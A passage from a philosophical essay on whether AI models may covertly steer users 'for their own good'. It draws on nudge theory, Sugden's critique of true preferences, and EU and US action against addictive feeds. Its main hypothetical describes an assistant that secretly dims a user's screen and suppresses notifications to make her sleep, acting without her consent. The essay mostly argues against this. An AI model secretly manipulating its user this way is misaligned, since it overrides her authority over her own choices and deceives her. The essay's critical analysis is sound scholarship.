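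Most people's wants adjust to their circumstances, often sensibly, so Hayek's point about culture is a challenge to Elster's idea too. Theorists have often applied the idea to the choices of poor and marginalised people, and critics also complain that these theorists end up deciding what those people ought to want.

On *relational* accounts, a person's autonomy depends partly on her relationships and surroundings. Some philosophers require what the Stanford entry calls substantive independence, which means that other people must not constrain her as she forms her desires and plans, even if she freely chose the constraint. The entry's objection is that this reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist happens to find acceptable. Christman's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025) mention a milder idea from Anderson's work, the social "scaffolding" of autonomy,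 which includes buildings and technology as well as other people.

A relational theorist would look at the rest of Hannah's life. Perhaps she can't change how the app ranks clips, her friends mostly keep in touch by sending them, and the local library has closed. She might then lack autonomy over her evenings even if she is happy with her preference and would accept how it formed. The obvious response is to change those conditions, for example by giving her control over the ranking. An assistant could support her autonomy by holding back interruptions when she asks, but one that secretly rearranged her evenings would be another influence she can't control.

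On all of these accounts, whether Hannah's preference is her own depends on how she regards it, what she would have accepted, what else she could do, or who controls her surroundings. The fact that a feed produced it doesn't settle the question. Her old taste for books has a history too. Perhaps her mother praised her whenever she read and sighed whenever she turned on the television. Unless someone checks whether Hannah would have resisted that influence, it is arbitrary to treat the reader as the real Hannah and the viewer as a corrupted version.

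### Who may replace a defective preference?

The shaped-preferences argument is partly right, because Hannah's preference for clips does carry less weight if it fails every test. If she despises her own scrolling, someone who makes it slightly harder frustrates a desire she would like to be rid of, which is less serious than frustrating one she values.

Even if Hannah's preference is defective, no one else gains the authority to replace it, just as her neighbour gains no claim to her bicycle if it turns out to be stolen. Hannah has a stronger case when it comes to her evenings, because a stolen bicycle has another owner and nobody else has a claim to her evenings.

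The Stanford entry distinguishes autonomy over a particular trait from autonomy as a general condition. Addicted smokers may be unable to control their smoking and still be autonomous people. Most adults have this basic autonomy, which is a barrier to unchecked paternalism, but young children lack it. So a corrupted taste in entertainment doesn't put Hannah in a child's position. She can still decide what to do about it, or choose to do nothing. If Parry is right that competent people have a right to control how others pursue their good, they don't lose that right whenever one of their preferences turns out to have a bad history.

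The argument also undermines the assistant's own results. Suppose that after three months Hannah would rather read again and says she is glad. The assistant's defenders would naturally cite her gladness. But they hold that preferences produced by software have less claim to respect, and the assistant produced this one without her knowledge. If a hidden process discredits her taste for clips, it also discredits her new taste for novels. They could reply that the assistant, unlike the video company, was trying to benefit her. That reply relies on the assistant's aim instead of the preference's origin, and they would have to show that reading really is better for her.

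Sunstein discusses a similar case in which Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and knows what is in them. The employer makes salads and fruit more prominent, and she starts choosing those and likes them a lot. Sunstein thinks her approval still matters, because the nudge would have failed the "as judged by themselves" standard if she had disliked the salad. He admits that this may not be entirely comforting when planners succeed by altering preferences, and recalls how the hero of Orwell's *1984* comes to love Big Brother. For Sunstein, requiring Gretchen's approval at least rules out nudging her toward lunches she hates. Someone who discounts shaped preferences would have to discount her approval too, and would lose even that limit.

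Hannah may have no settled preference. Sarah Raskoff, a philosopher, argues that nudges can violate what she calls *formative autonomy*, which people exercise when they settle an incomplete preference by deciding how much weight to give the considerations on each side. Her examples include whether to continue an unexpected pregnancy and whether to get a cochlear implant later in life. Choosing between books and clips matters much less, but the same reasoning applies. If two years of the feed have left Hannah unsure how she wants to spend her evenings, a hidden push towards novels would make part of that decision for her. On this view, an unsettled preference can be a reason for more restraint.

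### Which preferences should the steerer trust?

Anyone who uses the shaped-preferences argument has to say how many preferences it discredits. If feeds and advertising have discredited them all, "as judged by themselves" stops being a usable standard, because there are no sound judgements left to consult. Sunstein suggests inquiring directly into people's welfare, or finding out what informed people typically pick when they have to choose actively, but neither fits easily here. Inquiring into Hannah's welfare means deciding whether novels are better for her than clips, which brings back the objection that outsiders don't know. Informed people who choose actively also have feeds, which may have shaped their preferences too.

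The more plausible claim is that only some preferences are defective, but then the steerer has to identify them. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* describes this difficulty for economists, who want to call some choices mistaken while still treating choices as a guide to well-being, and without imposing their own values. A common solution is to appeal to people's "true" preferences. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

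The economist Robert Sugden doubts that such preferences exist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the model of human beings behind this approach. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) describes this model as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Economists are supposed to strip away the errors to find the agent's stable preferences. But they have no independent way of identifying the errors, and no reason to expect stable preferences once the errors have gone. A cafeteria customer who makes no mistakes may still take whichever dish comes first. If so, the director can't decide which dish to put first by working out what she would choose without error.

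Sunstein gives the example of Thomas, whose doctor stresses how much he stands to lose by refusing an operation. Thomas agrees to it and is content. Sugden's reply continues the story: shortly before the operation, Thomas looks at a website that presents the same facts the other way round, and wishes he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on the setting he makes it in, so it can't be used to decide which setting is right.

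In a bookshop on Saturday, Hannah is certain that she would rather read than look at her phone, but on Tuesday night, with the phone in her hand, she is certain of the opposite. Her Saturday preference may not be the more reliable one, even though she is calm and thinking about the long run. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) raises the possibility that people's considered preferences merely reflect social norms, so Hannah may say that she wants to read because it sounds better than admitting she prefers her phone.

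The founders of behavioural economics also disagreed about this. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* reports that Kahneman rejected another economist's "discovered preference" hypothesis but later endorsed libertarian paternalism, which aims to help people act on their true preferences. The article describes correspondence in which he and its author debated whether those positions were consistent.

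Doubts like Sugden's don't help justify steering by the assistant, however. According to *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2024), Sugden proposes that welfare economists should care about people's opportunities, which have value whether or not people's choices reveal consistent and stable preferences. For Hannah, this would mean keeping both novels and clips within easy reach and letting her choose, even if she chooses differently on Tuesdays and Saturdays. Someone convinced that feeds have made people's preferences unstable could accept this proposal and have no reason to steer anybody.

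### Preferences that people reject

Sugden does accept nudges in one kind of case, where people themselves acknowledge a failure of self-control. At a dinner party described in *Nudge*, Thaler noticed his guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen. They thanked him at once, and they could have followed the nuts into the kitchen, so Sugden thinks it reasonable to conclude that they wanted the outcome Thaler had nudged them towards.

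He suspects that such cases are less common than behavioural economists believe. He imagines Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually has the cake anyway, and drafts eight explanations she might give. She admits in only one that she meant to resist and couldn't. In the others she says, for example, that she will eat better when she is older, that experts keep changing their advice, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. A dietician might consider these bad reasons. But Jane doesn't think she is making a mistake, so the dietician can't claim to be correcting one that Jane recognises.

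Sunstein's survey on self-control problems is only modest evidence against this. Just 15 percent of respondents agreed strongly that they had such a problem. Sugden points out that respondents could agree because of any problem, however small, in any part of life, and that the question began by saying that many people have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly 0.1 percent of users a week, or up to 6 percent a year if nobody locks an account twice. Many more gamblers could regret their gambling, because some who do will never press the button.

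Bart Engelen and Viktor Ivanković defend the idea of true preferences in *What I Really, Really Want* (2025). On their view, a person's true preferences are those she already has that are more fundamental and stable than her impulses and that express the kind of person she is or hopes to become. They argue that anyone who denies that some preferences are more a person's own than others cannot make sense of autonomy or authenticity. This would be a problem for antipaternalists, who usually rely on both concepts.

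The best reply to Sugden seems to be that people can often identify preferences they reject, which doesn't require an inner rational agent. Hannah can say "I hate that I do this" about her scrolling without knowing how she would spend every evening if nothing influenced her. Her statement might reflect a social norm, as Špecián warns, but that becomes less likely if she repeats it for months, in different moods and to different people. When she rejects a preference in this way, it has less claim to respect by her own standards, whether it came from a feed, an advertisement or her mother.

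Engelen and Ivanković go further and support government nudges towards true preferences. They regard those preferences as hard to identify but think surveys and statistics can help. People remain free to resist a nudge that steers them the wrong way. But statistics describe groups. Suppose that 70 percent of heavy viewers who used to read wish they still did. An assistant that steers the whole group towards novels steers the other 30 percent away from what they want. Those people can resist only if they notice the steering, and Hannah does not know why the video app has become slow.

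An AI assistant has much more information about Hannah than a government does, but most of it is about her behaviour. In *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, summarises an article in which Jonathan Stray and two co-authors argue that watching someone's choices can't reveal what she wants or what is best for her. That applies to an assistant reading old library records as much as to a company counting clicks. The assistant needs to know what Hannah thinks of her own preferences, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

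In Ruth's case, the argument would have some force if she had complained for months that she couldn't stop watching. But the assistant knew only of late replies and missed mornings, which are signs that she was short of sleep, not that she rejected her wish to keep watching.

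## Is it inconsistent to accept commercial steering and reject benevolent steering?

The company that runs Ruth's assistant has another reply, which applies even if her late-night preferences were entirely her own. A video company steered her for years to make money, and she never complained. If she accepted that, she can hardly object to an assistant that used much the same methods to get her to sleep.

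Supermarkets make the reply more persuasive. Ivanković and Engelen point out that supermarkets put sweets and magazines at the counter, and milk and eggs at the back so that customers have to cross the whole shop to reach them. *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* (In Due Course) adds that owners arrange supermarkets for their own benefit, in some ways against customers' interests, and that one arranged for customers would be almost unrecognisable. It seems perverse to accept a layout that gets shoppers to buy more sweets than they meant to but object to one that gets them to buy fewer.

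At its strongest, the consistency argument runs as follows.

1. It is acceptable for a video company to steer Ruth by deciding what comes first on her screen and when her phone interrupts her.
2. The assistant steers her by the same means.
3. The only important difference is that the video company does it for profit and the assistant does it for her good.
4. Steering someone for her own good is no worse than steering her for profit.
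5. So it is acceptable for the assistant to steer her.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is close enough to the truth to grant for now, but the others are harder to defend.

### Two ways to be consistent

Even if the feed and the assistant are alike in every way that matters, a consistent person could either accept both or reject both. The argument gives no reason to prefer accepting them.

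Suppose a town council has let a paint factory discharge waste into the river for years but refuses to let a hospital do the same. The hospital can fairly complain of unequal treatment. The council could respond by allowing the hospital's discharge or stopping the factory's, but it would have to find out what the waste does to the river to decide which.

Some critics of nudging would also restrict commercial manipulation. Levine, in *qualms about Behavioral Economics*, describes a perspective from which manipulation is a more fundamental problem than obesity or tax evasion, because each new technique leaves people less able to decide for themselves how to live. On this view, advertising's long history of manipulation is a reason to worry about advertising. Systemic Justice Project's *why rely on the nudged to nudge the nudgers* (2015) also favours restricting companies. It criticises Thaler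 for expecting consumers to change the incentives of the companies that manipulate them, and argues that this remedy is far too small.

An objector who thinks both the video feed and the assistant are wrong can consistently concentrate on the assistant because it is new and easier to stop. The assistant's defenders might reply that nobody is going to abolish video feeds, so accepting both is the only realistic option. But people often put up with one wrong because stopping it would be too difficult, and still refuse to add another. A council that couldn't afford to close the factory could still consistently turn the hospital away.

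### Do companies threaten autonomy more than governments do?

Ivanković and Engelen think philosophers have concentrated on the wrong nudgers. Most of the literature is about governments, but the two call governments' occasional experiments "a drop in the ocean" of existing influences. Companies have been using the same techniques for much longer and with more money. They also have stronger incentives to nudge, since they can't tax people or pass laws to get what they want.

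One of their examples is a *decoy*, an option that a seller includes only to make another look better. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: the website for $59, the printed magazine for $125, or both for $125. Of 100 students, 84 chose both. When Ariely left out the print-only subscription, which hardly anyone wanted, only 32 of 100 chose both and 68 chose the website alone.

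If a government nudge reduces people's control over their choices by exploiting such habits of mind, so does a market nudge. Ivanković and Engelen argue that market nudges are in fact worse, partly because three principles restrain governments in liberal democracies and don't restrain companies:

- Government nudges should be mild, meaning cheap and easy to avoid.
- They should promote people's interests as those people see them.
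- Officials should be able to justify them in public.

Governments sometimes break these principles, and Ivanković and Engelen accept that officials have interests of their own, such as winning the next election. But their claim is about institutions. If a government secretly nudged citizens against their interests, journalists, courts and voters could punish it for violating a standard it was supposed to uphold. A company that did the same might suffer some bad publicity, but few people would have expected it to uphold that standard.

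Companies do sometimes nudge customers towards what those customers want. Ivanković and Engelen call a market nudge a *Pareto nudge* if it raises profits and also serves the customer, and *exploitative* if it raises profits at the customer's expense. Defenders of markets expect competition to favour the first kind, because customers who feel cheated will go elsewhere, but Ivanković and Engelen doubt that customers will notice. People forget purchases, think that advertising works on everyone but themselves, and find reasons afterwards for whatever they bought. One gym with room for 300 people had 6,000 long-term subscribers, having correctly expected that many would hardly ever come. Competition can even make things worse. Sunstein, who wants companies to steer people towards better choices, concedes that in markets such as credit cards and mobile phone plans, a company that declines to exploit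 customers' mistakes may lose business to rivals that do exploit them.

The other reason is that market nudges accumulate. Each company has to keep up with its competitors, so a healthier market may contain more nudges. Ivanković and Engelen call this accumulation *nudge stacking*. Even if every nudge is mild, a shopper who meets enough of them will probably fail to resist some.

Ivanković and Engelen's reasons for judging market nudges worse than government ones concern the institutions around the nudger, and an AI company is a market agent too. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that people who tolerate commercial nudges have even less reason to reject an AI's benevolent steering. Ruth didn't elect the company behind her assistant, and it had no duty to defend its bedtime policy in public. The dimming was mild in that she could turn the brightness up, but the assistant was secretly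 promoting her interests as the company saw them. Its steering may have been a Pareto nudge, since well-rested customers may also be loyal. But Ivanković and Engelen's account gives us no reason to expect the company to keep protecting her sleep if it later found that tired customers paid for more services.

So premise 3 is false, or at least incomplete, because a kind aim doesn't replace the constraints that make government nudges more tolerable. The comparison gives some support to benevolent steering by a public body that is open about what it does, but very little to secret steering by a well-meaning company.

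### Mark White's defence of the profit motive

The philosopher Mark White disputes premise 4. In *The Manipulation of Choice* (2013), he argues that steering people for their own good is worse than steering them for profit. If White is right, someone can consistently accept the feed and reject the assistant.

White (2013) argues in *The richness of personal interests* that policymakers know too little about people's real interests and necessarily substitute their own idea of them. Jonathan Anomaly's review of White's book for the Independent Institute repeats the example of a keen exerciser who visits a doughnut shop every morning. She may go because it reminds her of her childhood, she needs cheering up before work, she can't be bothered to make breakfast, or she fancies the cashier. A planner who nudges her away from the doughnuts presumes to know that none of these reasons is good enough.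 The shop doesn't presume this, because it wants only her money. Ivanković and Engelen quote White's remark that businesses are "not presuming to make decisions for their customers in their own interests".

White also thinks people know what to expect from businesses. A customer assumes a car dealer will try to get as much money out of her as possible, so she can be on her guard. She doesn't expect the same from a government department that claims to be helping her.

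This is partly right. It explains why a person might laugh off an advertisement for cream cakes but resent a colleague who quietly moved the biscuits out of her reach. It also fits Quong's account of what is wrong with paternalism, since the assistant treated Ruth as if she lacked the willpower to manage her own bedtime.

Ivanković and Engelen answer that being presumptuous is only one way to be disrespectful. A company that exploits people's weaknesses to take their money, and offers them no help in avoiding this, shows that it doesn't care whether they live as they want to. One could add that a company that designs its feed around people's inability to stop watching also assumes they have little willpower, and profits from it. Companies also aren't always candid about wanting money. Many spend a good deal on convincing people that they care about customers' health or the environment.

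They also doubt that a general expectation of being influenced protects anyone. The philosopher Luc Bovens points out that subliminal messages would hardly become permissible if a government announced that it was going to use them. To defend herself, a customer would need to know which techniques a company was using and when, and companies have an incentive not to tell her. In Justice Everywhere's *Nudging and Market Influence*, Ivanković questions whether people's expectations of today's markets should carry any moral weight. For example, a landlord ought to return deposits even if everyone in town expects him to keep them.

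Other critics find White's position unstable. Salvat, in *Mark D. White, Manipulation of Choice, Ethics and Libertarian Paternalism*, notes that White thinks it wrong to deceive people for their own good but acceptable to deceive them for profit. Deception then can't be what makes nudging wrong, so White can't object to paternalistic nudges as deceptive without arguing in a circle. Salvat also notes White's sympathy for public choice theory, which treats politicians as self-interested. If companies are excused because everyone knows they pursue their own interests, politicians should be excused for the same reason. Anomaly similarly argues that people ought to know by now that some government campaigns resemble propaganda. But Anomaly agrees with White that advertisers can't force anybody to buy, whereas governments can use coercion to rearrange people's options.

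White's case for tolerating market nudges is therefore weak, because companies can wrong people without presuming to know what is good for them. The case against benevolent steering is stronger, because even if the feed wrongs Ruth by exploiting her, the assistant may still wrong her by presuming to know what is good for her. Her expectations also matter, since she had some idea that a video app would try to keep her watching but no such warning about an assistant that managed her calendar. Although the assistant's company also wants her money, it can't claim the plain commercial motive that White finds reassuring.

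### How far do people accept commercial steering?

Premise 1 requires commercial steering to be acceptable, and the usual evidence for this is that people put up with it, but they may have other reasons for doing so. Ruth may not have known how the feed worked, or may have disliked it and stayed because her friends sent her clips. Most people in the trial on X had already been using the algorithmic feed, but it was the default, so some may never have considered the alternative. People can also think something is wrong without wanting to ban it, as most do about lying to friends.

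European law already restricts some commercial steering. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

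Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself fall under the ban. European law therefore allows much commercial persuasion, but not all of it.

The European Commission has begun to apply the Digital Services Act to the design of feeds. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features broke the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. On 6 November the Commission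 added a preliminary finding about TikTok's main feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok allegedly broke the law by failing to assess these risks properly and to reduce them.

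In the United States, the pressure has come from lawsuits. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children.

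Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, lists the changes Meta would have to make for users under 18. They include a default limit of two hours a day, no use between midnight and 6 a.m., no notifications overnight or during school hours, no "like" counts, and the option of a feed whose algorithm isn't designed to encourage endless scrolling. A federal judge still had to review the agreement when the states announced it.

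This isn't a general rejection of commercial steering. The Commission's conclusions are preliminary, and TikTok calls the February ones "categorically false". Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports that the company has faced five preliminary findings so far but no far-reaching consequences. Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the settlement is worth about a month of revenue. About $5 billion of the settlement depends on other companies joining in.

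Opponents of censorship have also criticised the verdicts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, which would get around Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It adds that experts dispute the science of social media addiction on which the verdicts rely.

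Still, society does not seem to have simply accepted feeds. The coalition of states that sued Meta included attorneys general from both parties. Most of them are elected, and they presumably did not expect the suit to lose them votes. But lawsuits are only indirect evidence of public opinion, and many people who approve of them probably still use feeds.

The consistency argument also depends on why people object to feeds. Most of the recent cases are about harm, and many are about children. Someone who wants to restrict feeds only because they damage teenagers' mental health can't use the same reason against an assistant that helps an adult sleep. The AI Act's ban probably wouldn't cover Ruth's assistant either, since it applies only where significant harm is at least likely. To reject both kinds of steering consistently, an objector needs a reason that also applies to harmless steering,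 such as the loss of control over her own choices. Articles 25 and 38 of the Digital Services Act come closer to that reason, because they protect users' ability to decide, regardless of whether the decision would have hurt them.

The Meta settlement is also hard to reconcile with the view that only the aim of steering matters. It would stop notifications overnight, as Ruth's assistant did, yet few people are likely to find the settlement insulting. It applies to minors, lets parents lift the limits, and came out of a public lawsuit, whereas the assistant imposed its measures on an adult without telling her.

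### What difference does one more nudge make?

In a looser version of the consistency argument, Ruth's autonomy is already under so much pressure that the assistant can hardly matter. Naked Capitalism's *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (2016) finds the autonomy objection "a bit strange" for a related reason: we are all subject to countless influences every day and don't notice most of them. Sunstein observes that doctors, friends and spouses also appeal to people's automatic responses, and thinks it would be extreme to condemn all this as manipulation. Ivanković and Engelen reply that a practice can be common and still be objectionable. But they admit that the intuition is hard to give up and nobody has a precise measure of how much a nudge reduces someone's control.

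The intuition is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Ruth meets 30 nudges in an evening, each with an independent 3 percent chance of diverting her from what she meant to do. The chance that she resists all of them is 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or about 40 percent, so the chance that at least one diverts her is about 60 percent. A thirty-first nudge changes this figure only if she has resisted the other thirty, so it adds 3 percent of 40 percent, or 1.2 percentage points, whereas the first nudge added 3 points.

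| Nudges already present | Chance of at least one diversion | Increase from one more nudge | Expected number of diversions | Increase from one more nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 points | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.2 points | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 60% | 1.2 points | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1 points | 3.0 | 0.03 |

After a hundred nudges, one more barely changes Ruth's chance of getting through the evening without being diverted. But it adds 0.03 to the expected number of diversions, just as the first one did.

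Which figure matters depends on how diversions harm her. If she has promised herself an evening entirely without her phone, the first diversion breaks the promise and a second makes things little worse, so the right figure is the chance of at least one diversion. If she loses ten minutes of sleep to each diversion, the right figure is the expected number of diversions, and the thirty-first nudge reduces her sleep by 18 seconds on average, the same as the first. Most complaints about lost time and lost control seem to be of this second kind, but the claim that one more nudge hardly matters gets much of its appeal from cases of the first kind.

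Both figures depend on the assumption that each nudge leaves the others as effective as before. That may not hold, because noticing and resisting an influence takes effort. Ivanković (2019), in *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement*, builds a theory of autonomy on the assumption that people's capacity for reflection is limited, and Ivanković and Engelen argue that the attention people use to resist nudges is unavailable for anything else. Suppose that the thirty-first nudge tires Ruth slightly, so that every nudge now has a 3.1 percent chance of diverting her instead of 3 percent. The expected number of diversions rises from 0.90 to 31 × 0.031, or 0.96. The extra nudge therefore adds about 0.06 expected diversions instead of 0.03, because it also makes the other thirty nudges more effective.

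An added nudge could also weaken the others. People learn to ignore advertisements, and if the thirty-first nudge irritated Ruth so much that the chance for each fell to 2.8 percent, the expected number would drop to 0.87. Some nudges might also cancel each other out. Ivanković and Engelen say the evidence is missing, and they want psychologists to study whether people in crowded environments tune nudges out or become overwhelmed. Until then, we don't know whether existing influence makes further influence matter less or more, and it gives the assistant's company no general licence to add its own.

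The answer probably varies between people as well. Ivanković and Engelen cite research suggesting that scarcity, whether of money or anything else, occupies people's attention and weakens their self-control. They worry that market nudges therefore burden the poor most. A benevolent steerer may have a similar problem, because it would tend to pick out people who seem to be struggling. The assistant chose to steer Ruth because she was short of sleep, which probably also makes it harder for her to notice that her phone has begun to steer her.

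## Can benevolent steering be justified as a remedy for harmful steering?

Assuming the video feed harmed Ruth, the company behind her assistant can also argue that the assistant protected her from someone else, like a friend who steps between her and a pushy salesman. Even firm opponents of paternalism allow people to protect one another from third parties. Mill denied that society may force a sane adult to do something merely because it is good for him, but he accepted that it may use force to stop people from harming each other.

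### Protecting consumers from advertisers

In 2016, British companies spent £143 million advertising junk food, while public services spent £5.2 million on awareness campaigns. Giacoletto (2018), in *An offer they can refuse?*, cites these figures and argues that governments may use nudges to counter manipulative advertising. Such advertising harms people when it gets them to buy things against their own interests, and Mill's harm principle allows governments to prevent harm.

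Giacoletto describes two kinds of nudge. One draws attention to what an advertisement leaves out, such as the fat in a snack or the health risks of a cigarette that Marlboro associates with freedom. The other arranges people's surroundings to suit their own goals, whatever advertisements they have seen, as when a supermarket puts recipe leaflets beside the vegetables. The nudges must be noticeable and easy to resist, and the government must publish a nudge's purpose when it isn't obvious. For example, customers can see that a cafeteria puts salad first, but not whether the manager did so for their health or for profit.

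Mill's principle doesn't quite support this conclusion, because it permits society to restrain whoever does the harm. Stopping a tobacco company from advertising restrains the company, but putting the salad first acts on the customer, who hasn't harmed anybody. Acting on the victim is sometimes right. Anyone may pull a stranger out of the path of a flying brick, because there is no time to ask and almost everyone would agree. But Ruth had been staying up late for years, and her assistant could have asked her about it on any afternoon.

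Giacoletto also relies heavily on nudges being easy to resist. On this view, customers go along with nudges that suit their preferences and resist those that don't, so the government needn't know what they want. This is too optimistic, since nudges work partly on people who aren't paying attention. If nudges were so easy to resist, much the same would apply to advertising, since a shopper can walk past a poster as easily as a salad. There would then be little manipulation left to counter.

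LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* goes further and defends some manipulative campaigns. One Californian anti-smoking advertisement played on male fears, after tobacco companies had spent years presenting cigarettes as manly and sexy. The article argues that manipulation is less bad when it counters other manipulation. That depends on whether the advertisement cancels the earlier message, so that a man who sees it decides roughly as he would have done without either, or leaves him with two distorted ideas about cigarettes and virility. In the second case, he may smoke less but has no more control over his decision. Giacoletto reports that the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson is sceptical of counter-manipulation because it reduces people's autonomy.

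### Facebook's Click-Gap

A platform can also apply a remedy to its own feed. In April 2019, Facebook introduced Click-Gap, a ranking change meant to slow the spread of misinformation. Facebook compares how many clicks a website gets from Facebook with how many it gets from the rest of the internet. Many people reach the *New York Times* from outside Facebook, so its gap is small. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that runs influence operations, designs its articles to attract clicks on Facebook and has little following elsewhere, so its gap is large. Facebook ranks posts lower if they link to sites with large gaps. The measure is crude and may also demote a good small publication.

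The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call Click-Gap paternalistic because Facebook did it to make users better informed, regardless of whether they wanted it. They think it is justified, since everyone affected could reasonably endorse it. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, replies that it isn't paternalistic. Facebook probably had commercial motives too, which would be enough to clear it of the charge if paternalism required a purely benevolent motive. A company could then avoid the charge by not caring about its users, which Donohue considers absurd advice.

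Donohue argues that paternalism is wrong because someone takes over a decision that belongs to someone else. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but she would normally overstep by insisting on a blue one instead of a red one. Donohue thinks that decisions about Facebook's ranking belong partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society, because the platform influences so many people and many depend on it. Users can therefore demand more say over the feed in general, but they have no special complaint about Click-Gap. Donohue also doubts that they have a strict right to opt out, because they were never entitled to the previous ranking and opting out could defeat an attempt to stop false stories from spreading.

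This defence depends on who has the right to decide, not on protecting users from a third party, and it does little to justify steering by Ruth's assistant. Facebook was changing its own ranking, whereas Ruth's bedtime is up to Ruth. A video company's earlier interference doesn't give the assistant's company a say in it. Click-Gap also protects people other than the user whose feed it changes, since someone who never sees a false story can't pass it on, while Ruth's late nights mostly affect Ruth.

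### What a remedy has to show

For counter-steering to count as protection, it has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone has identified a harmful influence that the person has not knowingly accepted.
2. The remedy acts on that influence or its effects.
3. The remedy is in proportion to the harm.
4. No gentler measure would work.

Suppose a caller imitates the voice of Ruth's brother and begs her to send money at once. Her assistant recognises the fraud, holds the transfer for ten minutes and tells her why. The harm is specific and serious, the delay is short, and a general warning might not reach her in time. Most antipaternalists could accept this intervention, especially if Ruth can still send the money afterwards.

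The assistant's campaign for her sleep is much harder to justify as a remedy. The assistant had detected that she slept too little, but not how much of this was the feed's fault. Loneliness or noisy neighbours might have kept her awake. Holding back the video app's notifications at least counters one of the ways the app brings her back, but dimming the screen doesn't, because the screen would also dim if she were reading a novel or writing to her sister. The company also can't say that gentler measures had failed, since it hadn't tried any.

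### Gentler remedies

The gentlest measures for the user are those that remove the influence at its source, because they restrain the company and require nothing of the user. London, for example, banned advertisements for unhealthy food on its public transport, and the video company could stop sending Ruth notifications after eleven. Giacoletto prefers nudges to bans because bans limit companies' speech and may cut off the income that pays for free websites. Those are real drawbacks, but nudging avoids them by targeting the consumer instead of the company.

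*Disclosure* tells people about an influence and lets them decide how to respond. In a study that Giacoletto cites, sales of the fattiest products fell by between 4 and 5.7 percent, depending on the supermarket, after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Disclosure may do less against a stronger influence. In the e-book experiment, most of the chatbot's effect remained despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label. Campaigners can also publicise what companies do. *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"* recommends learning from tobacco control, which shifted attention from smokers' judgement to the companies' misconduct. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't treat the people it protects as weak or foolish.

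*Boosts* train people's judgement instead of changing what they see. Ruth could learn how feeds hold her attention and practise deciding, before she opens the app, how long to watch. Public health researchers use both nudges and boosts, and *Utilising behavioural data to promote climate-healthy behaviour* argues that the charge of manipulation is especially misplaced against boosts, because they strengthen people's abilities and are completely transparent to them. This makes boosts respectful but not necessarily effective, since Ruth would have to use her new skill when she was tired, against a company that can test thousands of versions of its feed.

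User controls let a person choose how to change what she sees. They might include a switch for late notifications, or the feed without profiling that European law requires the largest platforms to offer. Many people never touch these settings, but an assistant could help by offering to change them. If Ruth's assistant had asked whether to silence the video app overnight and she had agreed, her phone would have behaved just as it did in the original story, but the decision would have been hers.

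Counter-steering is more intrusive than labels, training or better settings, because someone else decides how the person's surroundings should change. It also depends most on the remedy argument, since an antipaternalist can support the other options without that argument.

### When removing the influence is not enough

In the X experiment, switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes, and they kept following accounts the feed had led them to follow. Removing a harmful feed may therefore prevent further damage without repairing the damage already done. If so, removal, the gentlest remedy, doesn't fully work, and the case for a more active one is stronger.

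But it is much harder to say what a person's opinions should be restored to than what a clean river is. Suppose a user named Omar has spent two years on an algorithmic feed, followed twenty political activists and become more hostile to immigration. One option is to restore the opinions he held two years ago, but that would also undo the effects of changing jobs, reading the news and arguing with his friends since then.

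An AI system could instead aim for the opinions he would now hold if he had used a chronological feed. That is a better target, but nobody can observe it. An experiment measures only the average effect on a group, and a system that pushed everyone back by that amount would move some people too far and others not far enough.

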